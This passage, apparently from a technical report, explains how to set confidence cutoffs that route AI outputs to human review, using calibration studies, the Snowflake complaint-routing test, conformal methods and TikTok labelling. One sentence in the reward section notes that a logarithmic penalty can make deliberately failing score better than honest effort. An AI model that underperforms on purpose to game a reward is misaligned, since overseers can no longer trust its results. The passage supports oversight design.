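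A review trigger therefore needs a rule for outputs with missing confidence scores. If the software sends them to a person, a prompt edit that causes scores to go missing could put almost everything in the review queue. If it accepts them, the same edit switches off review, and nobody may notice until an audit sample reveals the errors.

Even when a model's stated confidence is readable, it can change greatly with the prompt. In *PRAIB*, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) had five models write peer reviews of papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5, as reviewers at those conferences do. A small Qwen model rated its confidence 5 in 35% of reviews under one prompt and in 77% under another. If a conference had accepted only reviews with a confidence of 5, it would have accepted more than twice as many under the second prompt.

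GPT-5 shifted similarly, but lower on the scale. It gave a 3 in 3% of reviews under one prompt and 27% under the other. DeepSeek-V3 was stable, but only because it gave a 4 at least 99% of the time under both prompts. Human reviewers used the whole scale, and about 42% chose 3 or lower. Żurawicki and colleagues compared the models' confidence with human reviewers' confidence, not with whether the reviews were correct, so the study doesn't show which prompt produced better confidence ratings. Because ratings can change with the prompt, a cutoff is specific to the prompt as well as the model.

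### Why stated confidence tends to be too high

Training on human feedback may raise the confidence that models state. In this training, people compare a model's answers, and the model is adjusted to make the kind they prefer more likely. Michael and colleagues suggest that people may prefer answers that sound sure, but they didn't test this. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. The version of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had trained to follow instructions stated about 88% confidence on average, while averages for the version without that training ranged from 19% to 52%. But this kind of training changes many things at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of human preferences.

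Another cause is grading that rewards guessing. Developers often train models on problems with known answers and give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that this encourages a model to guess when it is uncertain. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. The reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so the model gets the same score whether it claims 95% or 30% confidence in that guess.

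In the Egen study, hidden states held more information about correctness than stated confidence did, and Miao and Ungar investigated why. They fitted two linear predictors to the hidden states of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one for how often the model would solve a question and one for the confidence it would state. Each predictor's output rises along a particular direction in the hidden state. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In a Qwen model, the similarity between the two predictors' directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer, which suggests that the model's stated confidence was determined by something other than the information that tracked its accuracy.

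The relationship got worse when one prompt asked for both a confidence rating and a solution. Using a related measure, Miao and Ungar found a similarity of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 with the combined prompt. They attribute the drop to interference from reasoning. That explanation is doubtful, because their combined prompt asks for the rating before the model has written any reasoning. It is also hard to reconcile with LifeEval, where the larger reasoning models were much better calibrated than the chat models.

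### Rewards for honest numbers

If the reward ignores stated confidence, an obvious remedy is to include it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains a method of this kind called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani and colleagues developed at MIT. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and its reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second part is the Brier score of a single answer. A correct answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence costs 0.81.

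Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 95% confidence earns about 0.24 on average, while stating 60% earns 0.36. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals the true probability *p*, and it is then *p*². Because *p*² grows with *p*, the model still earns more by getting more answers right.

A logarithmic penalty also favours honest probabilities, but it can make an honest attempt at a hard question score worse than a deliberately wrong answer. With a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt would earn an average reward of 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. With the Brier penalty, the honest attempt earns an average of 0.09, so failing on purpose no longer gives a higher reward.

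Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared these rewards on Qwen3-8B in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They trained the model on maths problems and tested it on eight sets of maths questions and eight sets of other questions.

| Training | ROC-AUC, maths | ECE, maths | ROC-AUC, other | ECE, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
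| Reward for correct answers only | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| RLCR | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| RLCR after a preparatory stage | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

Rewarding only correct answers barely improved calibration on maths and made it slightly worse on other subjects. RLCR improved calibration a lot on maths and less on other subjects. However, the RLCR model's confidence still fell much less than its accuracy on harder problems. When Wang and colleagues moved it from an easier set of maths problems to a harder one, accuracy fell by 39.1% and average confidence by only 9.7%.

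They trace this to how the model responds before training. In this type of training, the model produces several attempts at each question, and those with higher rewards become more likely. Training therefore can't reinforce a confidence value that the model never states. Before training, fewer than 5% of responses from Qwen3-8B and two other models stated a confidence below 50%, so low values had little chance to become more common.

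The preparatory stage gives the model practice stating low confidence. Wang and colleagues had it attempt each question 50 times and gave every attempt a target confidence halfway between the share of attempts that succeeded and that attempt's own result, counted as 100% if correct and 0% if wrong. If 30% of the attempts succeeded, the target was 65% for a correct one and 15% for a wrong one. They trained the model on equal numbers of responses for each target value and left out the reasoning from wrong attempts so the model wouldn't learn to copy it.

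This stage improved ROC-AUC and ECE for all five calibration rewards tested, but the best ROC-AUC on non-maths questions was 0.74. That is close to the score in Yona and colleagues' simulation, which had to reject half of all correct answers. Qwen3-8B was wrong far more often than the simulated model, so a trigger would have to reject even more.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) shows what can happen when a model is trained with few low confidence targets. Cacioli had Gemma 3 4B answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, then trained it to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were correct. To avoid teaching the model false answers, the preregistered plan kept only questions on which the most common answer was correct, which removed nearly all the low targets. After training, the model stated 95% confidence on almost every question,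 and ROC-AUC fell from 0.55 to 0.51.

In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli put the other questions back, and ROC-AUC rose to 0.77. The trained model stated 5% confidence for about half its answers and 95% for nearly all the rest. Answers at 95% were right 77% of the time, so a trigger with a cutoff between the two values would accept about half the answers, and 23% of those would be wrong. The training also cut the model's accuracy on trivia from 57% to 50%.

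### Steering the number from inside

Miao and Ungar changed the model's hidden state while it was stating its confidence, without changing its weights. They had prompted the model to sound both more sure and less sure about the same questions and averaged the difference between the resulting hidden states. Adding a multiple of that difference raises the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowers it. For each new question, their linear predictor estimates the chance of a correct answer, and the software adds the amount that should bring stated confidence to that level.

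On a set of maths problems, the method cut expected calibration error from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5 7B. As tested, it takes a lot of compute because the confidence for each question is an average over 50 generated ratings. That confidence measures how often the model solves a question in general, so it can't be used to distinguish a right attempt from a wrong one at the same question.

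Steering helps if a person will read the model's stated confidence. For a review trigger, an organisation with access to the hidden states can compare the linear predictor's estimate with the cutoff directly and skip the 50 ratings.

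## Choosing a cutoff for routing consumer complaints

An organisation that has chosen which confidence score to use still has to decide how high it must be for an output to skip review. Snowflake's *Measure, Don't Guess*, a blog post from December 2026, works through that decision for US consumers' complaints about financial companies. Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis, was testing its own model. The post's figures are detailed enough to compare several ways of choosing a cutoff. The easiest is to copy a number from a vendor's guide.

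### Preset cutoffs

*Tuning Confidence Thresholds*, a guide from the classification software company Nyckel, suggests accepting answers that score 0.85 or above for routing support tickets, 0.90 for financial routing and 0.95 for medical triage. The cutoffs are higher where mistakes are more serious, and Nyckel advises buyers to adjust them later. In *Confidence Levels 101*, Gujjeti, the chief technology officer of the customer-service software company Zingtree, proposes releasing customer-service answers that score 95% or more and sending those between 85% and 94% to a person. According to PromptQL, another software company, the developer of JEV suggests starting with automatic action above 0.9 and human review below 0.5, leaving the buyer to decide how to handle scores between the two.

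A bank choosing a cutoff for routing complaints could find guides that support 0.85, 0.90 or 0.95. None of these guides gives an error rate for its cutoff, and none could give the bank's error rate, because that depends on the bank's own model and data.

A cautious preset cutoff can send many correct results to review. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026), in *RobustDefect-LLM*, built a prototype that sorts photographs of steel surfaces into six types of defect and sends a case to a person if its score is below 0.90. They picked 0.90 during development without a systematic search. The model made only two mistakes on 270 test images, but 237 images (88%) went to review. Both mistakes were among the 14 images that scored below 0.60. The model was right on all 223 images that scored between 0.60 and 0.90, so reviewing them would have corrected no errors.

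A cutoff of 0.60 would have caught the same two errors with 14 reviews, but that is only clear in hindsight, and two errors are too few to choose a cutoff from. The scores also came from an image classifier, and a language model only wrote the inspection reports. This classifier was underconfident, so the preset cutoff of 0.90 created unnecessary reviews. With an overconfident language model, the same cutoff could let many errors through.

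Moving a preset cutoff may also have little effect. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had eleven models rate how well they knew the facts a question required and decline to answer if the average rating was below a cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.8 only reduced the share of questions answered from 94.5% to 93.7% and the error rate among those answers from 11.5% to 11.2%. Raising it to 0.9 had a larger effect, reducing them to 87.6% and 10.3%.

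Rossum, which sells software that reads invoices, does attach an error rate to its default cutoff of 0.975. It says it calibrates its scores so that at most 2.5% of automatically exported documents should contain errors. However, the cutoff applies to each field of a document. If a document had ten fields, each with a 97.5% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, it would have a 22% chance of containing at least one error. A buyer would need to count how many exported documents contained errors to know which figure was closer.

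### Testing a cutoff on later complaints

Snowflake Decision is a decision model like JEV and Laya. It picks an answer from a fixed list and returns a probability for each option. Snowflake now offers it in public preview.

In the test, the model read each complaint and chose one of seven categories, such as mortgage, debt collection or credit reporting. The complaints came from an archive of the public database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US government agency. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the category in the CFPB's record.

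Snowflake first removed 375,179 repeated complaints from the archive, then another 513 near-copies from the 18,000 complaints it had drawn as candidates. Without this step, the final test could have included copies of the complaints used to choose the cutoff. It set aside 50 early complaints for writing the prompt and took three further samples, in order of date:

| Purpose | Dates | Complaints | Model agreed with the label |
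|---|---|---|---|
| Explore the scores | April 2015 to October 2019 | 300 | 86.0% |
| Choose the cutoff | October 2019 to July 2022 | 300 | 82.7% |
| Test the cutoff | July 2022 to February 2024 | 3,000 | 87.9% |

In the first sample, 138 of the 141 answers in the highest score range matched the labels, so the score looked useful. On the second sample, Snowflake tried every distinct score as a cutoff. It considered only cutoffs that accepted at least 100 complaints with a measured error rate of 5% or less, and kept the one that accepted the most. That cutoff, 0.905787, accepted 131 complaints with 6 errors (4.58%).

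Snowflake then applied the cutoff unchanged to the third sample. As in the Egen study, this guards against a cutoff that looked good only on the answers used to choose it. Snowflake also tried a cutoff of 0.8 for comparison.

| | Cutoff 0.8 | Cutoff 0.905787 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 2,340 (78.0%) | 1,524 (50.8%) |
| Errors among accepted answers | 158 | 55 |
| Accepted-error rate | 6.75% | 3.61% |
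| 95% upper limit on that rate | 7.67% | 4.50% |
| Sent to review | 660 | 1,476 |
| Errors in the review queue | 204 | 307 |

Before the test, Snowflake had required the upper limit to be below 5%. The higher cutoff met this requirement, but 0.8 did not. The higher cutoff also added 816 complaints to the queue. The model had got 103 of them wrong, which works out to about eight extra reviews for each additional error that reached a person.

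Credit reporting complaints rose from 32.7% of the first sample to 60.7% of the last. Snowflake left this change in place, which makes the test more realistic, since a company also has to apply a cutoff to complaints that arrive after choosing it. But the drop in the error rate from 4.58% to 3.61% could then be due to an easier mix of complaints, chance, or both. One cutoff covered all seven categories, and a low overall error rate can hide a much higher one in a small category.

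Snowflake also did not check the labels independently. A complaint about a debt collector that damaged someone's credit record could fit two categories, but only one counted as right. Some of the 55 errors may therefore be reasonable answers, and some answers that matched the labels may be wrong, so 3.61% is strictly the rate of disagreement with the CFPB's records. The CFPB also cautions that its complaints are not a representative sample of consumers' experiences, so a bank would need to repeat the test on its own complaints.

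### What six errors in 131 can establish

Snowflake's upper limits match a standard calculation, the exact binomial or Clopper–Pearson limit. For *k* errors among *n* accepted answers, it is the error rate *p* at which *k* or fewer errors would turn up only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05$$

With no errors, only the first term remains, and the formula becomes the one used earlier for audits of Instacart's catalogue. With 55 errors in 1,524 answers, it gives 4.50%. If the true error rate were any higher, the chance of seeing 55 or fewer errors would be less than 5%.

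The limit remains valid even though the number of accepted answers also depends on chance. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proves that, for a fixed cutoff and independent cases, the number of errors among accepted answers follows a binomial distribution once the number accepted is known.

The limit is about 8.8% for the selection sample, which had 6 errors in 131 answers. The measured rate of 4.58% was below Snowflake's 5% target, but the true rate could still have been above it. If the true rate had been exactly 5%, about 52% of samples this size would have had six or fewer errors. The limit would have been below 5% only if the sample had two or fewer errors. Even 8.8% is a little optimistic, because the formula assumes a cutoff fixed beforehand and Snowflake chose this one after looking at the errors.

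A company may need fewer than 3,000 test complaints. If the measured error rate is about 3.6%, roughly 700 accepted answers are enough to bring the limit below 5%. If the cutoff accepts half of all complaints, the company would have to label about 1,400 to get them. The required sample grows as the measured rate approaches the target, and at 4.58% it is more than 7,000 accepted answers.

### A cutoff based on costs

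The 5% target in Snowflake's test was a choice, and an organisation can instead calculate a cutoff from the costs of reviews and errors. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is right, *L* the loss from an uncorrected error, *c* the cost of a review, and *h* the catch rate.

Accepting the answer without review costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Reviewing it costs *c*, plus the loss from errors that the reviewer misses, which is (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)*L*. Accepting is cheaper when

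$$(1-p)L < c + (1-p)(1-h)L$$

The terms on the right that don't involve *h* cancel most of the left side, which leaves (1 − *p*)*hL* < *c*, or

$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{hL}$$

If a review costs $2, reviewers catch 80% of errors and an uncorrected error costs $50, the cutoff is 1 − 2/40 = 0.95. The table shows how the cutoff changes with the loss and the catch rate, with the review cost still at $2.

| Loss from an error | Catch rate 80% | Catch rate 40% |
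|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| $50 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| $500 | 0.995 | 0.99 |

A lower catch rate makes each review less valuable, so the cutoff falls. If *hL* is less than *c*, no answer is worth reviewing, however doubtful it is. Reviewers can also change correct answers to wrong ones. If they did this to 2% of correct answers, with each mistake costing $50, the cutoff in the main example would fall from 0.95 to about 0.93.

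*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule but assumes that every field has the same chance of being wrong after review, regardless of its score. Under that assumption, review is cheaper when *p* is below 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *r* is that chance. A fixed catch rate seems more realistic for a review queue, because a reviewer who misses one error in five will leave more errors in a batch that started with more.

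Instead of using the formula, an organisation can also add up the costs at each candidate cutoff on labelled cases. The table below shows these totals for Snowflake's 3,000 test complaints, using the invented costs from the example and counting each disagreement with a label as an error.

| Policy | Cost of reviews | Cost of remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | $0 | $18,100 | $18,100 |
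| Cutoff 0.8 | $1,320 | $9,940 | $11,260 |
| Cutoff 0.905787 | $2,952 | $5,820 | $8,772 |
| Review everything | $6,000 | $3,620 | $9,620 |

Snowflake's cutoff is the cheapest of the four, although another value could be cheaper. The 816 complaints that scored between the two cutoffs had an error rate of 12.6%, so reviewing one of them saved about $5 on average and cost $2. The error rate near the cutoff matters here because the accepted-error rate is an average over all accepted answers, and it can be low even when the lowest-scoring ones are still worth reviewing.

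### Why the cost formula needs calibrated scores

The formula compares *p* with a fixed number, so *p* has to be a true probability. A score that ranks answers well but is too high or too low puts the cutoff in the wrong place.

*TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a cutoff can work when a model's probabilities are miscalibrated. JEV judged whether 500 emails were phishing attempts, and the paper assumed that missing an attack was as bad as 20 false alarms. Under that assumption, software should flag an email if the probability of phishing is above 1/21, or 4.8%. JEV was underconfident and gave nearly all the legitimate emails a probability higher than that, so the rule flagged 498 of the 500 emails, though about half were legitimate.

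In another test, JEV rated the priority of support tickets, and rating a ticket too low cost twice as much as rating it too high. Choosing JEV's most probable rating cost 1,080 units per 10,000 tickets, while using its probabilities to choose the rating with the lowest expected cost cost 2,300. The second policy would have been the best one if the probabilities had been well calibrated. JEV's confidence was a good guide to which of its answers were wrong on these tasks, so a company that measured only discrimination would not have expected the higher cost. For two weaker models, choosing by expected cost did save money.

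The number that a product labels "confidence" may not be meant as a probability in the first place. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, explains that JEV rescales the probability of its top answer according to the number of options *m*:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{m\,p_{\text{top}} - 1}{m - 1}$$

A sample reply published by Snowflake fits the same formula, with a probability of 0.954 for the top answer of three and a confidence of 0.931. If the complaint test used this scale, a confidence of 0.906 with seven categories would correspond to a probability of about 0.919. The cost-based probability cutoff of 0.95 would then equal a confidence of 0.942 with seven categories, but 0.90 with two. A company that added or removed categories and kept the same confidence cutoff would unknowingly change the probability it required.

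When scores are poorly calibrated, an organisation can use labelled cases to rescale them before applying the formula, or choose the cutoff by total cost, as in the table above. The second method needs no calibration because it counts the errors at each cutoff.

### Learn then Test

Snowflake used one sample to choose a cutoff and another to test it. Learn then Test, a method that Brom credits to Angelopoulos and colleagues, can do both with one labelled sample. Like Jung and colleagues' method for LLM judges, it works down a list of cutoffs fixed in advance, stops at the first failure, and keeps the last cutoff that passed. For each cutoff, it calculates the probability of seeing this few errors or fewer among the accepted answers if the true error rate were exactly at the target. The cutoff passes if that probability is at or below a chosen limit, such as 5%.

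The method skips cutoffs that accept too few answers to pass even if all of those answers are correct. With a 5% limit, a cutoff needs at least 59 accepted answers for a target of 5% errors and at least 299 for a target of 1%.

The selected cutoff meets the error target with a probability of at least 95% over the choice of labelled sample. This guarantee depends on stopping at the first failure. The method can select a cutoff that misses the target only if the first such cutoff it tests passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. If the method searched the whole list for the lowest cutoff that passed, each cutoff that misses the target would have a chance of passing by luck, so the probability of selecting one could exceed 5%.

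Snowflake's cutoff would have failed this test on the selection sample, because the probability would have been 52%. On the 3,000 test complaints, the probability is below 1%.

Another way to allow for repeated testing is to divide the permitted risk among the cutoffs. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) does this with ten candidates and a total risk of 10%, so each cutoff has to pass at 1%. Even with no errors, a cutoff then needs at least 44 accepted answers to meet a 10% error target, or 13 to meet a 30% target. By the same calculation, Snowflake's 5% target would require at least 90.

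Brom compared Learn then Test with the simpler rule of taking the lowest cutoff whose measured error rate meets the target. JEV and several versions of Laya classified what a user was asking for into one of five options. The simple rule missed its accuracy target in 147 of 190 evaluations, each with thousands of random draws of the labelled sample, while Learn then Test missed it in none. A simple explanation is that the measured rate is about as likely to be too low as too high, so a cutoff that only just meets the target will often miss it on new cases.

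### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control limits a slightly different quantity. In its simplest form for review triggers, each case counts as a loss of 1 if its answer is accepted and wrong, and 0 otherwise. With *n* labelled cases, the method picks the lowest cutoff at which

$$\frac{\text{accepted errors} + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

where *α* is the share of all outputs that the organisation allows to be both accepted and wrong. The added 1 treats the next, unlabelled case as if it were an error. The guarantee is that the probability of the next output being accepted and wrong is at most *α*.

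Suppose a company tolerated 2.5% on this measure. With Snowflake's 300 selection complaints, the method would allow at most six accepted errors, because six give 7/301, or 2.3%, and seven give 8/301, or 2.7%. The company would therefore choose the same cutoff as Snowflake. Any lower cutoff must have accepted a seventh error. With only six, it would have accepted more complaints at an error rate below 4.58%, and Snowflake would have chosen it instead. On the test complaints, 55 of 3,000 answers, or 1.8%, were both accepted and wrong.

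This guarantee is weaker than Learn then Test's in two respects. Like the guarantee in *SCOPE*, it holds only on average over possible labelled samples. It also covers the share of all outputs that are accepted and wrong, which is lower than the accepted-error rate. If 2.5% of all complaints are accepted and wrong and the cutoff accepts half of them, 5% of the accepted answers are wrong.

The method measures accepted errors as a share of all outputs because raising the cutoff cannot increase that share. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* notes that raising the cutoff can increase the accepted-error rate, which is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. For example, if a higher cutoff removes ten correct answers and no wrong ones, the same errors make up a larger share of the answers still accepted.

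If the score is poor, either method will send more cases to review than necessary. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives the smallest share of cases that any such method must hold back as (*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*), where *μ* is the share of cases the model gets wrong and *α* is the highest error rate allowed among accepted cases. Snowflake's model was wrong on 12.1% of the test complaints, so a perfect score could have achieved a 5% error rate by sending 7.4% to review. The actual cutoff sent 49.2%, though it also brought the error rate below 5%.

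### When future cases differ

Both guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the labelled cases together with the future ones would not change the statistics. In practice, future cases have to resemble past ones. A random sample of last month's complaints meets this condition for other complaints from last month, but not necessarily for next month's.

Brom tested cutoffs in conditions where the assumption fails. A cutoff set on English requests to make JEV's accepted answers 95% accurate met that target in only 8 of 51 other language versions. Cutoffs set on clean text also missed their targets when requests contained ordinary typing errors. Even on new English and Portuguese requests from outside the original data, the methods with a margin for chance met their targets in only four of six cases, and Learn then Test was among the methods that failed. *When Can Conformal Risk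 Control Certify LLM Outputs?* reports that a cutoff set on one dataset missed its target on another in 14 of 16 tests.

Snowflake's test on later complaints is useful for this reason. It shows that this cutoff still worked when the mix of complaints changed, though it doesn't guarantee the same for future complaints.

An organisation can respond to change by choosing the cutoff again. In Brom's tests with changing data, choosing it again every period met the target most often when the model was getting worse. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) recommends recalibrating once a monitor detects enough drift, and notes that this takes few resources because the model needs no retraining. Recalibrating still requires fresh labels, which an organisation could take from its regular audit samples.

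### Cutoffs set by reviewer capacity

All these methods set the error rate or the cost first, and that determines the size of the review queue. tianpan.co's *Abstain or Escalate*, a post on a personal engineering blog, recommends starting with the queue size instead. If a system handles 100,000 cases a day and sends 15% of them to people, reviewers get 15,000 cases. At three minutes each, those cases take 750 hours a day, which requires about 95 full-time reviewers.

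To set a cutoff this way, an organisation sorts a recent sample by score, works out what share its staff can read, and puts the cutoff just above that share. A team that could read 22% of Snowflake's test complaints would set the cutoff at about 0.8. The accepted-error rate would then be 6.75%. If that were too high, the organisation would have to hire more reviewers, use a better score or limit the system to easier complaints.

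The workload estimate can also be wrong. Snowflake's chosen cutoff sent 56.3% of the selection sample to review but 49.2% of the test sample. A company using the first figure to plan for 3,000 complaints would have expected 1,690 reviews and got 1,476. If the estimate had been too low instead, complaints would have been left waiting. Changing the cutoff every day would keep the workload steady, but the accepted-error rate would vary, and a limit calculated for one cutoff would no longer apply.

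When staff time is short, the complaints most worth reviewing are not always those with the lowest scores. Under the cost formula, a review is worth (1 − *p*)*hL* on average. With a catch rate of 80%, reviewing a complaint that has a 40% chance of error and a possible loss of $50 saves an average of $16. Reviewing one with a 10% chance of error and a possible loss of $500 saves an average of $40.

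A large queue may also reduce the catch rate. PromptQL warns that reviewers tend to rubber-stamp cases when a queue is too wide, though it gives no data. The blog post gives 8% to 15% as a sustainable review burden for most consumer products, also without a source. Snowflake's 49.2% is far above that, so a company that copies its cutoff should check whether reviewers still catch errors at that volume.

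### Two cutoffs

Some systems use two cutoffs, which divide the scores into three bands. Designers disagree about what to do with each band:

| Source | High scores | Middle scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| tianpan.co | Release the answer | Send to a person | Decline and direct the user elsewhere |
| Nyckel | Act automatically above 0.90 | Send to a person | Treat as uncertain below 0.60 |

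Deepchecks, which sells software for evaluating language models, uses a similar rule to grade outputs, labeling high-scoring ones good and low-scoring ones bad and leaving those in the middle for people to judge. In a fraud-detection example from the Alan Turing Institute's *Confidence Thresholding*, people review the lowest-scoring cases instead. Transactions above 90% confidence go through, those between 70% and 90% get more automated checks, and those below 70% go to an analyst.

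Sending only the middle band to people makes sense if a low score means that the system can't help and somebody else can. A bank can't turn away a complaint just because a model gave it a low score, so a person has to route the low-scoring complaints as well. Low-scoring answers can also be correct. In the steel study, 12 of the 14 images that scored below 0.60 had the right label, so discarding them would have lost six correct answers for every error removed.

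A lower cutoff can still save money if reviewers treat complaints above and below it differently. Suppose a clerk can either check the model's answer for $2, catching 80% of errors, or route the complaint from scratch for $6 without mistakes. If each error loses $50 and *p* is the probability that the model's answer is correct, checking costs an average of $2 + $10 × (1 − *p*). Routing from scratch is cheaper than checking when *p* is below 0.60, and accepting the answer unchecked is cheaper when *p* is above 0.95, so the clerk would check only the answers in between.

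Organisations can test two cutoffs together with the same exact binomial limit. Badshah and colleagues prove that the limit holds for any fixed pair in their system, where the second cutoff decides which answers get a web search. But trying many pairs requires a larger margin for chance. Ten possible values give 45 pairs with one cutoff below the other. If a company divided a 10% risk equally among these pairs, each would need at least 58 accepted answers without an error to meet a 10% error target, compared with 44 for each of ten single cutoffs.

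## One cutoff across unlike cases: video moderation and company delistings

TikTok uses two cutoffs to decide which short videos a model can label without a person. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the system, which their company runs in production, in *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance*. The company uses the labels to train the smaller models that moderate the platform and to measure how common each kind of problem content is.

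A separate system handles removals. According to The Korea Times' *Inside TikTok's transparency center* (2026), it removes a video automatically only when its confidence is high and refers ambiguous cases to moderators. TikTok took down 184 million videos in the first quarter of 2026 and later restored 8.8 million, about 5%.

### How TikTok decides which videos people label

For a fairly clear-cut category such as clickbait, one person used to label each video. Now a model labels it first, using the video frames and the text, and TikTok accepts the label if the model's confidence is high. Otherwise, a person labels the video too. If the person and the model disagree, a second person labels it and TikTok uses the majority label.

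The confidence score is the probability that the video breaks the rule. TikTok treats the video as a violation if the score is above the upper cutoff and as clean if it is below the lower cutoff. People label the videos in between. TikTok's simplest labelling model, trained on 1 to 5 million human-labelled videos per category, produces this probability directly. A newer AI agent outputs its verdict as text, and Chen and colleagues don't explain how they would get a probability from it.

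For sexually suggestive content, they tried many pairs of cutoffs and scored the combined human and model labels by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged videos that are violations) and recall (the share of violations that get flagged). They then looked for the pair that let the model label the most videos while keeping F1 at or above the human level of 0.730.

An F1 of 0.73 is a modest standard, since it could mean that 27% of flagged videos are clean and 27% of violations go unflagged. The best pair gave the model 38.2% of the videos, but the reported saving in production is 27%. Chen and colleagues call the higher figure theoretical and don't explain the gap. Choosing the pair and measuring its saving on the same sample may have inflated the higher figure.

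The saving varied a great deal between categories:

| | Sexually suggestive content | Clickbait | Improper promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labour saved | 27% | 52% | 85% |
| Cost saved with TikTok's own model, as published | 25% | 48% | 79% |
| The same, if the model labels every video | 20% | 45% | 78% |
| Cost saved with a commercial model, as published | 13–18% | 25–34% | 42–56% |
| The same, if the model labels every video | −24% to −7% | 1–18% | 34–51% |

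The published cost savings match a calculation that counts the model's cost only for videos it labels without a person. But the model has to label every video before TikTok can identify the high-confidence labels. Chen and colleagues put the cost of a commercial model at 34% to 51% of the cost of a person, so using one for sexually suggestive content would cost more than it saves.

Two gaps make the labour figures harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues report their best system's accuracy for clickbait and sexually suggestive content, but not for improper promotion, where the saving was largest. They also say that sexually suggestive content needs two labels per video and that the model replaces one of the two people, so a person still sees every video. They don't explain how this fits with the model alone labelling 27% of videos.

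### Why more models added little

TikTok could save more labour by replacing the remaining people with a second or third model. Chen and colleagues decided against this because the extra models often gave the same label as the first, so a majority vote would add little. They give no figures for how often the models agreed, but other studies do.

Hossain and colleagues, who measured how often LLM judges make the same mistakes, also converted the overlap into an effective number of independent judges:

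$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ̄* is the average correlation between their errors. The three leading models had a correlation of 0.56, which makes them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten smaller judges with a correlation of 0.21 were equivalent to about 3.5. Using more accurate models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors are more strongly correlated.

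A majority vote of models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, had somewhat better results. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) compared votes by three people and by three models with a single human reviewer in two policy areas. The people's vote raised F1 by 3.4 and 2.7 points. The models' vote scored 1.8 and 0.6 points below the single reviewer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro alone did better than the models' vote in both areas. But the models' vote wrongly flagged fewer clean items than Gemini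 did, so it could still be useful where false alarms are the main problem.

TikTok's own results show that a second model is worth having when it has information the first lacks. On sexually suggestive content, the simplest model was 71.0% accurate and the agent 79.0%. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when the agent relabelled only the cases the simpler model was unsure about. The agent can get extra information by looking up earlier decisions, reading longer definitions and zooming in on part of a frame.

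### Company records in DelistBench

TikTok tells the model which rule to check and can therefore use different cutoffs for clickbait and improper promotion. In other work, the model is trying to identify the category that matters most.

*DELISTBENCH* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied such a case. Banks buy databases that record events such as delistings, when a company's shares leave a stock exchange. To check a database for missing or wrong records, an analyst has to search public notices for each company. The researchers, at the National University of Singapore, had five models with web search do this instead. For each listing, each model had to determine whether anyone had formally announced a delisting by the end of 2020 and, if so, give the date and broad reason.

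The benchmark has 1,200 records in three equal groups: delistings announced by that date, delistings announced only later, and companies still listed. For the first group, Yao and colleagues counted a record as correct only if the answer gave the right status, exact date and reason. For the other two groups, an answer of "no" was enough.

They trained a small statistical model on 600 records to predict which answers were wrong. It used the answering model's stated confidence along with signs such as the number of sources cited, the length of the answer and how long it took. On another 300 records, they chose the cutoff that accepted the most answers with a measured error rate of at most 5%. They then applied that cutoff to the last 300 records, of which 95 were actual delistings. The table gives the published results and the counts for the other 205 records, which are calculated from those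 results.

| Model | Records accepted | Error rate | Delistings accepted | Of those, wrong | Others accepted | Of those, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 72.7% | 3.7% | 18 | 8 (44.4%) | 200 | 0 |
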